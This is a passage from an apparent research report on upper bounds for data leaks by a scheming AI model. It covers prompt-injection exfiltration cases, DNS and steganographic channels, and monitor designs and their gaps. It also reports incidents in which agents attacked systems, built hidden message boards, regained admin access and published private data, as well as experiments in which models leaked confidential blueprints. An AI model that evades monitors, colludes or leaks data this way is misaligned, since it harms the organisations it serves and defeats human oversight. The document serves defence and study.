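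Lan and colleagues also compared defences and found that changing the agent's instructions gave limited protection. Network controls were considerably more effective, in particular an allowlist of sites and a check on redirects, which are replies that send a request to a different site. This is encouraging for a defender who needs a bound, because those controls do not depend on the model's cooperation. But the attackers in the study collected the data on their own server, which a sensible allowlist would exclude. An allowlist is much weaker if the attacker can use a site already on it.

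Willison's collection includes such a case from November 2025. Google's coding tool Antigravity restricted its browsing agent to an allowlist, but the default list included a public site where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it, so the agent could leak data without contacting a forbidden site. Removing that site from the list prevents leaks through it, but not through other permitted sites that let strangers read what a visitor sends, and software developers use many sites where anyone can post text.

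Companies can also confine the tools. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) released a sandbox for the commands that its coding assistant, also named Copilot, runs on a developer's computer. The sandbox can restrict access to the internet, the local network, files and stored passwords, and an organisation can set rules that its developers cannot weaken. GitHub notes that running the model and isolating its tools are separate concerns. The sandbox limits what a command can send, but not what the model writes in its answer.

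A sandbox bounds leaks only while it holds, and researchers broke out of others in 2026. Lahav's *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) reports an escape from the Microsoft 365 Copilot sandbox that started with a malicious document. The attacker could then converse live with the victim's assistant, using its replies to decide what to ask next. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a similar result in a related Microsoft product, where a malicious add-on took commands from an outside server and sent back emails, files and chat history.

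Two-way contact of this kind makes a small channel more dangerous. A sender without guidance may have to transmit a lot to be sure of including something useful, but a receiver who can ask questions can first find out which file holds the password and then request only that line.

The surest fix is to remove the tool. An agent without web access cannot make web requests, whatever its goals. But the agent also loses the ability to do the work the tool was there for, and removing one tool does not close the other channels. Companies also tend to add tools over time. Faisal observes that as Copilot gained the ability to show images, write files and run code, each new ability became a way for data to leave.

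A checklist that protects a particular secret also has to cover every assistant that can read it, including assistants connected from other products. In August 2026 Varonis reported RovoBlast, a leak that one click on a link could start in Rovo, the AI assistant from the software company Atlassian. Rovo can read Atlassian's own products and also connects to Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack. If a company has closed every exit from Microsoft's Copilot but has connected its Microsoft files to Rovo, its documents can still leave through Rovo's exits.

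### Name lookups

Before a program can contact a website, it has to turn the site's name into a numerical address. To do this, it sends the name to a lookup service, part of the domain name system (DNS). If the local service does not already have the address stored, it passes the request on until the request reaches a server run on behalf of the site's owner. The owner can therefore learn which name the program looked up, even if the program never contacts the site.

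A firewall that blocks connections to unapproved sites may still allow DNS lookups, because almost every program on a network needs them. A full domain name can have up to 253 characters, enough to hold a 64-character key three times. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a DNS leak in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent needed user approval for most commands but not for a few network-testing commands, which could leak data through lookups. Anthropic removed those commands from the list that needed no approval.

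That repair relies on human approval, so it has the same weakness as a confirmation box for links. A stronger repair is to make the organisation's own lookup service answer only queries for approved names and refuse all others without forwarding them. The model can then no longer use names it invents, but it can still choose which approved names to look up and when. An outsider who can observe those lookups could learn something from the pattern, but far less than from a name the model had composed.

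### Who looks, and where

Most of the reports on Copilot come from companies that sell security products. Cato and Varonis both offer protection for AI systems, and Ravia's account of EchoLeak recommends Aim's product as a defence. Microsoft repaired the leaks, so they aren't in doubt, but the companies' commercial interest affects which leaks people look for. A dramatic theft from a famous product brings a security company more attention than a slow leak from an obscure one, and researchers have little reason to measure a channel that carries a few bits an hour.

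The choice of products is also uneven. Besides EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak and the two sandbox escapes, researchers found two leaks in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer version. The Next Web reports that Microsoft learned of the first, Reprompt, in August 2025 and fixed it in January 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered the second, CoSnitch, in August 2026, after Microsoft had fixed it.

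Seven reports about one family of products do not show that it leaks more than its competitors. These products have many users and access to valuable data, and each leak that researchers find gives the next team somewhere to start. An assistant that a company built for its own staff may have no published leaks only because no outsider has been able to test it. Defenders most need a bound for a powerful model on an internal network, and they may therefore find no published reports about that system.

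Researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish, as they did with EchoLeak and ReLeak, so the public list always lags behind what is known. When a company fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install or inspect, and some flaws may never get a public description. When Faisal wrote about ReLeak, two of its three entries in the public register of software flaws were still empty placeholders. Criminals who find a working channel have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

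AI has made the unpublished part larger. In the ProPublica article *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, Dudley and Burke (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Mythos had found hundreds of flaws in more than a dozen Microsoft products, including Copilot, Teams and SharePoint. Microsoft hurried to repair them, but many remained in July 2026. The article covers software flaws of all kinds, and most may have nothing to do with leaks from an assistant, but three of the affected products also appear in the Copilot leaks.

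Researchers now also use AI to look for leaks. Antipov reports that the Cato team directed AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next tests. If searching takes less effort, the number of published leaks will rise even if products are getting safer. An earlier year with few published leaks may likewise reflect how little searching people could do.

The published record also contains few measurements. MITRE's entry gives no rate, and the accounts of EchoLeak and SearchLeak do not measure how many bits per hour their channels could carry. A researcher who wants a company to repair a flaw needs to show only that something confidential got out, not how much could. Taler's single email title proves that the channel worked but gives almost no idea of how much a patient sender could have moved through it.

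### Repeated finds in a repaired product

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a useful test of how complete such a list can be, because skilled people searched it repeatedly for flaws and Microsoft fixed what they found. If a defender had drawn up a checklist from EchoLeak and SearchLeak on 1 July 2026, it would have covered images and included a warning about permitted sites that forward requests. Cato reported the first of the ReLeak flaws four weeks later. The checklist would have anticipated the ReLeak flaw that used images but missed the generated files. For the code interpreter, it would have relied on Microsoft's assurance that the sandbox had no network access.

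The Cato researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. A more favourable reading is possible, because Microsoft closed the routes that researchers reported and Cato knew of no customer whose data had left through ReLeak. Either way, defenders are in the same position, because each repair dealt with a known route while the product kept its ability to load images and gained new ways to write files and run code.

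A method that ecologists use to count fish might help estimate how many leak channels remain undiscovered. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team found 10 flaws in a product and another found 8, with 4 in common, the same method would suggest about 20 flaws in total. The teams would have found 14 of these, leaving about 6. If they had no finds in common, the method would give no finite estimate.

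The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find, but neither is true here. Varonis and Cato both found a route through Bing, but Cato published second and could have learned from the first report. Overlap from copying makes a list look more complete than it is. Flaws that are hard for everyone to find also make it look too complete, because both teams miss them.

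Even a reliable estimate would give only the number of flaws, and a defender needs to limit the number of bits leaked. In this example, the 6 remaining flaws might matter little if they all leaked data slowly, but if even one could carry a 64-character address, a single use would be enough to leak a key.

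## Encoded and hidden messages in permitted output

A company that keeps image loading, links and web requests has to let some output leave, but it can first search that output for forbidden or suspicious material. This content inspection will catch a model that copies a password into a web address. How much it helps set an upper bound on leaks depends on the form the data takes.

### Encoding, encryption and steganography

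Encoding puts data into another form by a rule that needs no key to reverse. A 256-bit secret takes 64 characters in hexadecimal and 43 in unpadded Base64, and an inspector who searches for the first version will miss the second. Software can reverse the well-known encodings before it searches, but nobody can list all the possible ones. A search that finds nothing therefore shows only that the secret did not leave in any of the forms the inspector tried.

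The inspector cannot read or search encrypted data without the key, but can still detect it because it looks random, unlike ordinary prose. Blocking everything that looks random would stop encrypted data, but it would also block many compressed files and document numbers.

Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking content, so an inspector has no reason to suspect it. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) distinguish this from cryptography, which conceals a message's contents but not its existence. They mention a British police force that encrypted its radio traffic and then found that nearby criminals reacted simply to the presence of encrypted signals. A sender can also encrypt a message before hiding it, so that an inspector who picked out the right words would find only apparent randomness.

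### The prisoners' problem

The scientific study of hidden messages dates from 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. A warden reads every message between them and will put both in solitary confinement if he detects a coded one, so they have to hide their plans in letters that look innocent. Researchers usually assume that the warden knows their hiding method but not the secret key the prisoners share.

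According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the prison story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor would report the number of missiles but not their locations, so each side had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly send forbidden data. A company with a scheming model faces much the same problem because the model, like the sensor, is already inside the boundary and has to transmit something to be useful.

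In the prison version, the model is Alice, an outsider is Bob and the company's monitor is the warden. Anderson and Petitcolas showed that Alice can send Bob a hidden message knowing only his public key, which he can give to anyone. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that, for a broad class of message sources, even perfect hiding requires no shared secret. A bound on leaks should therefore not depend on the model and the outsider never having agreed on a secret key.

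A passive warden only reads messages and raises the alarm, while an active warden changes them to destroy anything they might hide. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and received a reply asking whether father was dead or deceased.

### Statistical and computational security

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. Innocent messages follow one probability distribution, P, and messages with something hidden in them follow another, Q. The warden sees a message and has to decide which distribution produced it. Cachin measured how far apart the two are by their relative entropy:

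D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible messages x. If D is zero, the distributions are identical, and the warden does no better by reading the message than by guessing. Cachin called such a system perfectly secure.

If D is small but not zero, the warden has a slight chance of detecting a hidden message. Cachin proved that a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss a hidden message with a probability of at least 2 to the power −D. If D is 0.01 bits, he misses at least 99.3 per cent of them. But D adds up over independent messages. After 100 messages it reaches 1 bit, and the minimum chance that he has detected nothing falls to one half. After 1,000 messages, that minimum is about one in a thousand. A warden who keeps good records could therefore eventually catch a sender whose D is slightly above zero, but not one whose D is exactly zero.

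Cachin warned that these results are only as reliable as the description of innocent messages. For example, if innocent traffic consisted of random bits, encrypted messages would be indistinguishable from it, but no real warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

Cachin's warden has unlimited computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, replaced him with a warden who has limited time, and defined security through a game:

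1. The warden studies as many innocent messages as he likes, each drawn to fit the conversation so far.
2. He receives a box that takes in secrets of his choice. Either it hides them in its output, or it ignores them and produces innocent messages of the same length.
3. He says which kind of box he has.

The warden's advantage is the difference between how often he says "hiding" when the box hides secrets and how often he says it when the box does not. If those rates are 51 per cent and 50 per cent, his advantage is 0.01. A system is secure if no warden within the limits on time and queries can gain more than a stated, very small advantage.

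Hopper and colleagues proved that such systems exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already assumes they exist. The proof covers all traffic unpredictable enough that no possible next block of the message has a probability of one half or more, which is a mild requirement.

The sender also needs a supply of innocent messages. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford proved in the later journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography* that secure hiding is impossible without one. In the 2002 paper, they called this supply the weakest point of their constructions, which need several independent continuations of the same conversation. A person who has written an email cannot forget it and write it afresh, but software can restart a language model from the same point any number of times. A model inside a company's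 application may not control those restarts, but the defender should not assume that it faces the same difficulty as a human sender.

### The entropy ceiling

Perfect hiding limits how much a sender can hide. Let M be the hidden message, C an innocent output and S an output that carries M. If S has the same distribution as C, it also has the same entropy, so

I(M;S) ≤ H(S) = H(C)

On average, the hidden content cannot exceed the entropy of innocent output. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* shows that a sender can get arbitrarily close to this limit by using longer blocks of messages, if each innocent message depends on only a fixed number of earlier ones.

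Suppose an agent files one status report a day, and that honest reports would be green on 90 per cent of days, amber on 9 per cent and red on 1 per cent, with each day independent of the others. The entropy is 0.52 bits a day, so a sender that keeps to those frequencies needs about 496 days to leak a 256-bit key. A sender that reports all three colours equally often reaches the log₂ N ceiling of 1.58 bits a day and needs only 162 days. Anyone who knows how often red should appear would notice long before then. The entropy ceiling is lower than log₂ N, but it applies only if the sender avoids detection and somebody is comparing its reports with honest ones.

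The amount of information that free text can hide is limited, but the limit is high. If honest answers have an entropy of 1 bit per token, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, an answer of 1,000 tokens could hide 1,000 bits. That is nearly four 256-bit keys, though far less than the 16,600 bits that a free choice from 100,000 tokens at each step would allow. One key would fit into 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) write in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that the high entropy of natural language gives "ample capacity" for hiding information.

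The ceiling is also an average, so it has the weakness that Smith pointed out. If most honest answers are one word and a few are a page long, one of the long answers may have room for a whole key even though the average is only a few bits.

Anderson and Petitcolas derived a limit of this kind from compression. Many different texts have the same meaning, and a sender who must not change the meaning can hide information only in the choice among them. They were disappointed that the result was "an upper bound only", which does not tell a sender how much is safe to hide from a capable warden. A defender wants an upper bound, but this one is high, and it assumes a fixed meaning, whereas a model that writes the whole answer also chooses the meaning.

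### No innocent text to compare with

Both definitions of security assume that the warden has innocent messages to study. That is reasonable for a sensor, because its genuine readings follow from physics and can be checked against another sensor. But the only record of how a scheming model writes is its own output. If the model has hidden messages in its output since it was deployed, the company's logs contain no innocent sample. Anwar and colleagues call this problem circular, because collecting harmless text from a model requires already knowing which of its texts are harmless. They were discussing the reasoning that models produce before an answer, but the same problem applies to the answers.

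Text from a different model is a poor substitute. Models differ in style for ordinary reasons, including how their developers trained them, and a comparison would pick up those differences whether or not anything was hidden.

Measuring entropy from a model's own token probabilities can badly underestimate how much an adversarial model leaks. The software that runs a language model can record the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, and so how uncertain each choice was. But a model that has read a password may assign nearly all the probability to one next word because the password determines it. The recorded entropy is then close to zero, yet an outsider who doesn't know the password could not have predicted the word and learns something from seeing it. The outsider's uncertainty limits the leak, and the model's probabilities don't reveal it. Replay verification doesn't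 measure it either, because it only checks whether the logged model and inputs really produced the output.

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that three small models released in 2025 and 2026 (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) could all sometimes hide short messages in ordinary-looking answers when told to. The defender therefore cannot assume that models lack the skill to hide anything.

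### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no innocent text. A hidden message is useful only to those who can decode it, so the measure compares how much the same text helps a Receiver, which has the code, and a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt a task with a known right answer, once with the text and once without it.

Let U be the best score a reader can achieve and Z the text under suspicion. The usefulness of Z to each reader is the improvement in score:

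I_rec = U_rec(with Z) − U_rec(without Z)

I_sen = U_sen(with Z) − U_sen(without Z)

The steganographic gap is the difference between them:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing the gap, I_rec − I_sen, by I_rec gives a normalised gap of 1 − I_sen/I_rec. It is 0 if the text helps both readers equally and 1 if it helps only the Receiver.

One experiment used a puzzle in which a model follows a series of coin flips and reports which side the coin ends on. The researchers trained one model to reason with four code words in place of "heads" and "tails". This reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same text raised the accuracy of a Sentinel trained on two of the code words by 37 points, so the normalised gap, the share of the model's gain that the Sentinel missed, was 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a Sentinel that knew none of the code words and about zero when the same model was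 both reasoner and Sentinel.

The measure also responded as it should when the Sentinel improved. When the Sentinel had more time to reason about the text, it worked out the code words more often and the gap narrowed. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, and the gap widened with more training examples. The researchers had introduced these codes themselves, so the results show that the measure can detect a known code, but not how it would perform on one that a model had devised to avoid this test.

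Several of its limits matter for bounding leaks:

- The auditor has to choose the right task. In one experiment, the same encoded text showed almost no gap when the task was to answer the original question and a large gap when it was to spot remarks about being tested.
- The effect has to appear during the audit. A receiver who stores the message and acts on it months later leaves nothing to measure.
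- A Sentinel that is simply less able than the Receiver can produce a gap when nobody has hidden anything.
- A model that knows about the audit can deliberately do badly as the Receiver. Anwar and colleagues suggest concealing which Sentinel it is up against, so that it cannot tell how badly to do.

In the reasoning experiments, the same model writes and uses the text, so the auditor has access to the Receiver. When data leaks out of a company, the real receiver is an outsider. The auditor can use the model as a substitute, but the outsider may have a decoding key that the model lacks.

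The gap is also measured in points on the auditor's chosen score, and no formula converts it to bits. If the task is to state a 256-bit key exactly, a text that hides half of the key helps nobody complete it, so the gap is zero. Scoring each correct digit would fix that case. A password written in plain text also produces no gap, because the Sentinel can read it too, so ordinary content inspection has to catch it. A positive gap is good evidence that a text holds something the Sentinel cannot read, but a gap of zero does not limit what an outsider might learn.

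### A monitor that rewrites the output

An active warden can remove the places where a message could hide something without first determining whether it does. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* models such a warden as adding noise to each message, with a limit on how much he may distort it. Anderson and Petitcolas observed that if the variation that doesn't affect the content can be cleanly separated from it, and the warden understands the traffic as well as the prisoners exchanging it do, he can replace all of that variation with noise.

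Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, built a defence on this principle at the company Enclawed. A reference monitor is a tamper-proof security component that every action must pass through and that is small enough to analyse. This one sits between an agent and the outside world. Metere assumes that a human attacker has already compromised the agent, through planted text or a malicious add-on, and that the agent knows about the defence. The design does not depend on why the agent wants to leak, so it also applies to a scheming model, as long as the model cannot alter the monitor.

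Text passes through a series of stages that convert it to a standard form, look for passwords and random-looking strings, and control when and how often messages leave. Images and audio have their own filters. To test the monitor, Metere wrote 15 programs that hide data and matching programs that try to recover it, then estimated the mutual information between the bits that went in and the bits that came out.

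| Where the data hides | What the monitor does | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, look-alike letters, order of data fields | Converts them to one standard form | Nothing recovered |
| Spacing, punctuation, choice of synonym | Converts them to one standard form, if the operator has switched this on | Nothing recovered when on; everything recovered when off |
| Random-looking blocks of text | Flags them, and can delay or block the message | Nothing recovered when on; everything recovered when off |
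| Fine colour detail in images | Rounds each colour value to one of 64 levels | Receiver no better than chance |
| Average brightness of each image | Rounds it to one of 8 levels | At most 3 bits per image |
| Order of a batch of images | Sorts the batch by a fixed rule | 0 bits, down from about 4.6 for four images |
| Sounds too high or too quiet for people to notice | Removes them | Receiver close to chance |

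The settings in the second and third rows matter because, by default, the monitor enforces only the changes that cannot damage a legitimate message and logs the rest. In that mode it flagged every trial that used spacing, punctuation, synonyms or random-looking blocks, but let all of the data through. Metere presents this default as a way to avoid breaking anything on the first day. An operator who wants to claim a bound has to enforce the other changes too and accept some spoiled messages.

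Most of these results are weaker than they look. "Nothing recovered" means that one program, written by the monitor's designer, failed to get its data past the monitor. A different sender might do better. The brightness result is a true upper bound for that feature of an image. Whatever the sender does, only eight levels of brightness can come out, so brightness can carry at most log₂ 8, or 3, bits per image. Even at that rate, 86 images would be enough to leak a 256-bit key.

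The same reasoning applies to text. Replacing each set of synonyms with a single word reduces N, which lowers the ceiling. But sensible answers can still differ in meaning in many ways, and Metere does not give a total for the capacity that remains. The monitor also keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination, and delays or blocks further suspicious messages once the budget runs out. Its estimates are deliberately high for material it recognises as suspicious, but a message hidden in ordinary prose may not look suspicious and would then use little or none of the budget.

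The monitor has an optional stage in which a second language model rewrites the whole message to handle wording that no list of rules covers. Metere argues that this removes more than fixed rules can, but left it out of the tests because its results vary from run to run. If the second model is unavailable, the text goes out unchanged.

Anwar and colleagues tested rewriting as a defence, with discouraging results. They trained models to hide one yes-or-no fact in summaries of loan applications, using six methods, and a second copy of the model could read the fact every time. A light rewrite reliably removed the fact for only one method. A much heavier rewrite weakened the four methods that depended on layout or wording. But when the fact was hidden in the summary's meaning, such as in how favourably it interpreted the applicant's career, the second copy was still right at least 95 per cent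 of the time, because a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves a fact hidden in it.

The heavier rewrite also introduced errors into about 16 per cent of the summaries the researchers checked. In one, an applicant's annual expenses became monthly expenses, a twelvefold error. At one fact per summary, leaking a key would take at least 256 summaries, but an agent that processes loan applications could write that many in a day.

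Metere lists other gaps. The text stages do not check buttons, forms or the technical data attached to a message. The image filter does not remove coarser colour changes, because doing so would start to visibly alter the image. Data encoded as audible sound may get through, since no filter can reliably tell it from music. For images and audio, the monitor therefore exempts files that carry a digital signature from an approved program and filters everything else. A signature on a chart proves which program drew it, but the model may still have chosen the numbers it shows.

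### Timing and size

The timing and length of a message can both carry information that reading the content won't reveal, because the content may be entirely honest. Hopper and colleagues allowed for timing by attaching a time to every bit in their definition of a channel, and noted that two people could communicate through the timing of their emails alone. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, since an observer on the network can still see when data passes and roughly how much.

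Metere assessed three defenses against timing leaks, through tests or arguments from earlier work. A random delay only slows a leak, as other noise does. Rounding the sending times to a fixed grid left about a fifth of the channel open. Sending messages at a constant pace left nothing that the test receiver could use, though people then have to wait for their answers. The agent can still signal by choosing whether to send a message, so the system must also send dummy messages whenever the agent has nothing to say. The monitor can do this, but the feature is off by default.

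Metere's list of carriers also includes message size, but the table of results has no figure for it. The limit is log₂ N bits per message, where N is the number of lengths an outsider can distinguish. With 1,024 distinguishable lengths, each message can reveal up to 10 bits by its length, and 26 messages are enough to leak a 256-bit key. If the system pads every message to one of four lengths, the limit falls to 2 bits, and the same key takes 128 messages.

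## What changes when the model itself is the adversary

A channel has the same capacity whether a human attacker or a model acting alone uses it. But the two start with different advantages, so a model acting alone could leak either more or less than a human-directed attack does.

The table compares the two adversaries on seven points. The last column shows the error a defender is likely to make by treating a human-directed case as a measure of the model adversary.

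| Point | Human attacker | Model adversary | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Wants certain data, or wants to prove that a flaw exists | May never want to leak, or may keep leaking for months | Either |
| Knowledge of the system | Studies it from outside | Sees its own tools and their replies, but can misjudge the rest | Mostly understates |
| Access to data | Has to guess what is there | Reads it directly | Understates |
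| Planted instructions | Needs them | Does not need them | Understates |
| Ability to retry | Can practise on a separate account | May get only one try, or may have thousands of copies trying | Either |
| Persistence between sessions | Keeps notes | Has only what the system stores | Overstates, unless the model can save notes |
| Contact with a receiver | Sets up a server to collect the data | May have nobody to send to | Overstates, unless the model can publish |

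### No planted text and a direct view of the data

Much of the work in a published attack goes into making the model cooperate. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email had to get past a classifier, and then an employee had to ask a question that caused Copilot to retrieve it. A scheming model faces neither obstacle. Lan and colleagues found that data leaked with a probability of about 0.89, but that figure depended partly on how often the agent obeyed the planted text. A defender therefore cannot count the other 11 per cent as protection against a model that already intends to leak data.

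An outsider also has to write the instructions before seeing the data. They can ask for the newest message in a mailbox, or for anything that looks like a password, and hope that it is valuable, whereas a model that has read the mailbox can select what to send. Suppose a channel carries 10 bits per request. Sending a megabyte of email would take 800,000 requests, but sending the one 256-bit key in it would take 26. A human attacker can get a similar reduction by asking questions until the right file turns up, but this requires two-way contact. The model can select the key itself, so a one-way channel is enough.

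The model's knowledge of the system is less complete. It can read the descriptions of its tools and see the error when a request fails, which an outsider often cannot. But it may know nothing about the network around it or who is monitoring it, and its beliefs about the system can be badly wrong. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, most of OpenAI's agents already had the answers to their test, but they believed that the grading software also checked how they had found the answers. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the software did not make.

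Mistakes like this can waste a model's effort or expose it, but a defender can't rely on them, because an upper bound has to hold even for a sender that understands the system perfectly.

### The Zero Energy test

Published attacks show only what people have already thought of, and a capable model may find others. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level.

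The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the fictional company does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems in separate domains. Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for those domains. It had to recover the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the research domain's main administrator account.

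According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an unrelated fault stopping its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI gave the models only the objective, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier test networks.

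The conditions helped the models in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.
- Automated protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of them.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation.

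The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. But Zorz reports that AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved the results.

The absence of defenders is the hardest condition to allow for. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a US government exercise in which testers got into two organisations. A water facility quickly detected and isolated the attack, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Defenders like the water facility's might have stopped a model that took 15 hours, but defenders like the government organisation's might have made no difference.

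The test measured how well the models could break in, and a defender can learn little from it about leaking. A run succeeded when the model recovered the hash. The objective did not require the model to get data past content inspection, stay within a limit on outgoing traffic or deliver anything to an outsider, so success cannot be converted into bits leaked per hour. Because AISI told the models what to obtain, the result is also no evidence that they would choose to steal it.

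The result matters for the assumptions behind a bound. This type of hash is only 128 bits long, so a model that can reach one needs very little capacity to send it out. Any bound that relies on file permissions or on software that limits outgoing data also has to account for the possibility that the model could get around them, because software that restricts a model can have flaws.

Other tests found weaker abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI later found that the model could defeat a network with strong controls, though not one with every protection running. In separate challenges, Irregular tested evasion, which is closer to hiding a leak. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, so the newer model's greater skill at breaking in did not bring a similar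 improvement in evasion.

### Receivers, codes, memory and second tries

A human attacker usually has a server ready to collect the data, knows how to decode it, and can try again the next day if something goes wrong. A model may have none of these advantages. If nobody outside is looking for hidden messages, the model could put one in every answer and nobody would learn anything. Methods for hiding a message without a shared secret do not solve this problem, because the receiver still has to know where to look and how to decode the message.

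A system can supply the missing parts by accident. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face incident were supposed to work separately and, in most cases, without internet access. But they all used the same internal service to get software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent left a note there in May asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found the notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. They did not need to exploit a flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

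The board provided most of what a lone model lacks. The receiver was whichever agent read the board next. Agents first left notes as reminders to themselves, and these notes became a memory that outlasted any one session. An agent that failed could also pass its findings to another. The agents could write in plain words, so they didn't need a secret code. They later developed a common format for sorting messages and addressing one another.

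OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which erased the board, but by 8 July the agents had made another in the same service. Later, agents running a different model recovered material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. So deleting a model's conversation history does not remove its memory if the model can write somewhere that a later session can read.

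These receivers were other agents inside the company, but a leak also has to reach someone outside it. Once the agents were online, they could create an outside destination without a human partner. They stored data in someone else's account at an outside company. OpenAI reports that some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset on the same site, where anyone could have read it.

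Anthropic found something similar when it assessed four incidents from its own security tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The tests were meant to run offline, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, obtained an email address and registered an account on a public software repository. A defender who assumes that a model has no receiver therefore also assumes that it cannot publish anything or open an account.

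The effect of retries is harder to judge. Human attackers can practise on their own copy of a product, where failures have little consequence, but a model inside a company may expose itself the first time it fails. Suppose each use of a channel has a 10 per cent chance of detection, and detection ends the leak. A sender that needs one use succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but one that needs 26 succeeds only about 6 per cent. Getting caught can also have worse consequences for a model than for a person, because the company can shut down every copy. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for its incident.

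But a widely used model also gets many chances. If it tries to leak data in one session out of 10,000 and a company runs 100,000 sessions a day, it makes about ten attempts a day. A safety test of 100 sessions would have a 99 per cent chance of containing no attempts.

The lack of a receiver, a code, memory or retries can greatly reduce how much a model is likely to leak. But it lowers the upper bound only if the defender can enforce it, for example by preventing the model from writing to any storage that outlasts the session. Otherwise the defender has to assume that the model may find what it needs.

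### Access to the weights

A model cannot read its own weights merely by running. The software uses the weights to calculate each token, but the model's context contains only the text and other material that the application supplies, so a model asked to write out its weights would have nothing to copy. To leak them, it would need access to the files where the company stores them.

Passwords can enter the model's context during ordinary work, such as when an agent opens a settings file, so a bound on leaked passwords has to assume that the model knows them. A defender can separately safeguard the weights by keeping the files where the model and its tools cannot reach them. After its incident, OpenAI moved the affected models' checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

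A model with access to its weight files would still have to get a very large amount of data out. The earlier estimate of about 219,000 years for a terabyte applies only if the model has to use a slow channel. With an ordinary internet connection, it could copy the weights as a normal file transfer.

Restricted storage also works only as long as the model cannot bypass its permissions. During the July incident, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. The cluster supported the machines that ran the tests, and controlling it is not the same as having the stored weights. But the incident shows why a claim that "the model cannot reach the files" needs testing, particularly for models as skilled as those in the Zero Energy test.

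### Experiments on unprompted leaking

We can't infer whether a model would leak data from its ability to do so. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, included a corporate espionage experiment on 16 models from several developers. Each model played an AI agent that handled email for a fictional military contractor and could read confidential blueprints and send messages without human approval. The researchers told the model to serve American interests, then showed it emails in which the contractor's leadership moved away from that goal. Another company, which claimed to share the model's goal, asked it for the blueprints.

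Nobody told the models to leak. In the main version, the emails also made clear that the model was not at risk of being replaced and that leaking would not increase its influence, so self-preservation could not explain the result. The researchers ran each model 100 times. All 16 leaked, in anywhere from 4 per cent of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 leaked in 99 per cent and GPT-4o in 6 per cent.

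Results for Claude Opus 4 show how much the situation mattered:

| Situation | Runs in which Claude Opus 4 leaked |
|---|---|
| No conflict over goals and no threat to the model | 0% |
| Conflict over goals only | 57% |
| Conflict over goals and a threat to replace the model | 96% |
| The same, with an instruction not to disclose confidential information | 75% |

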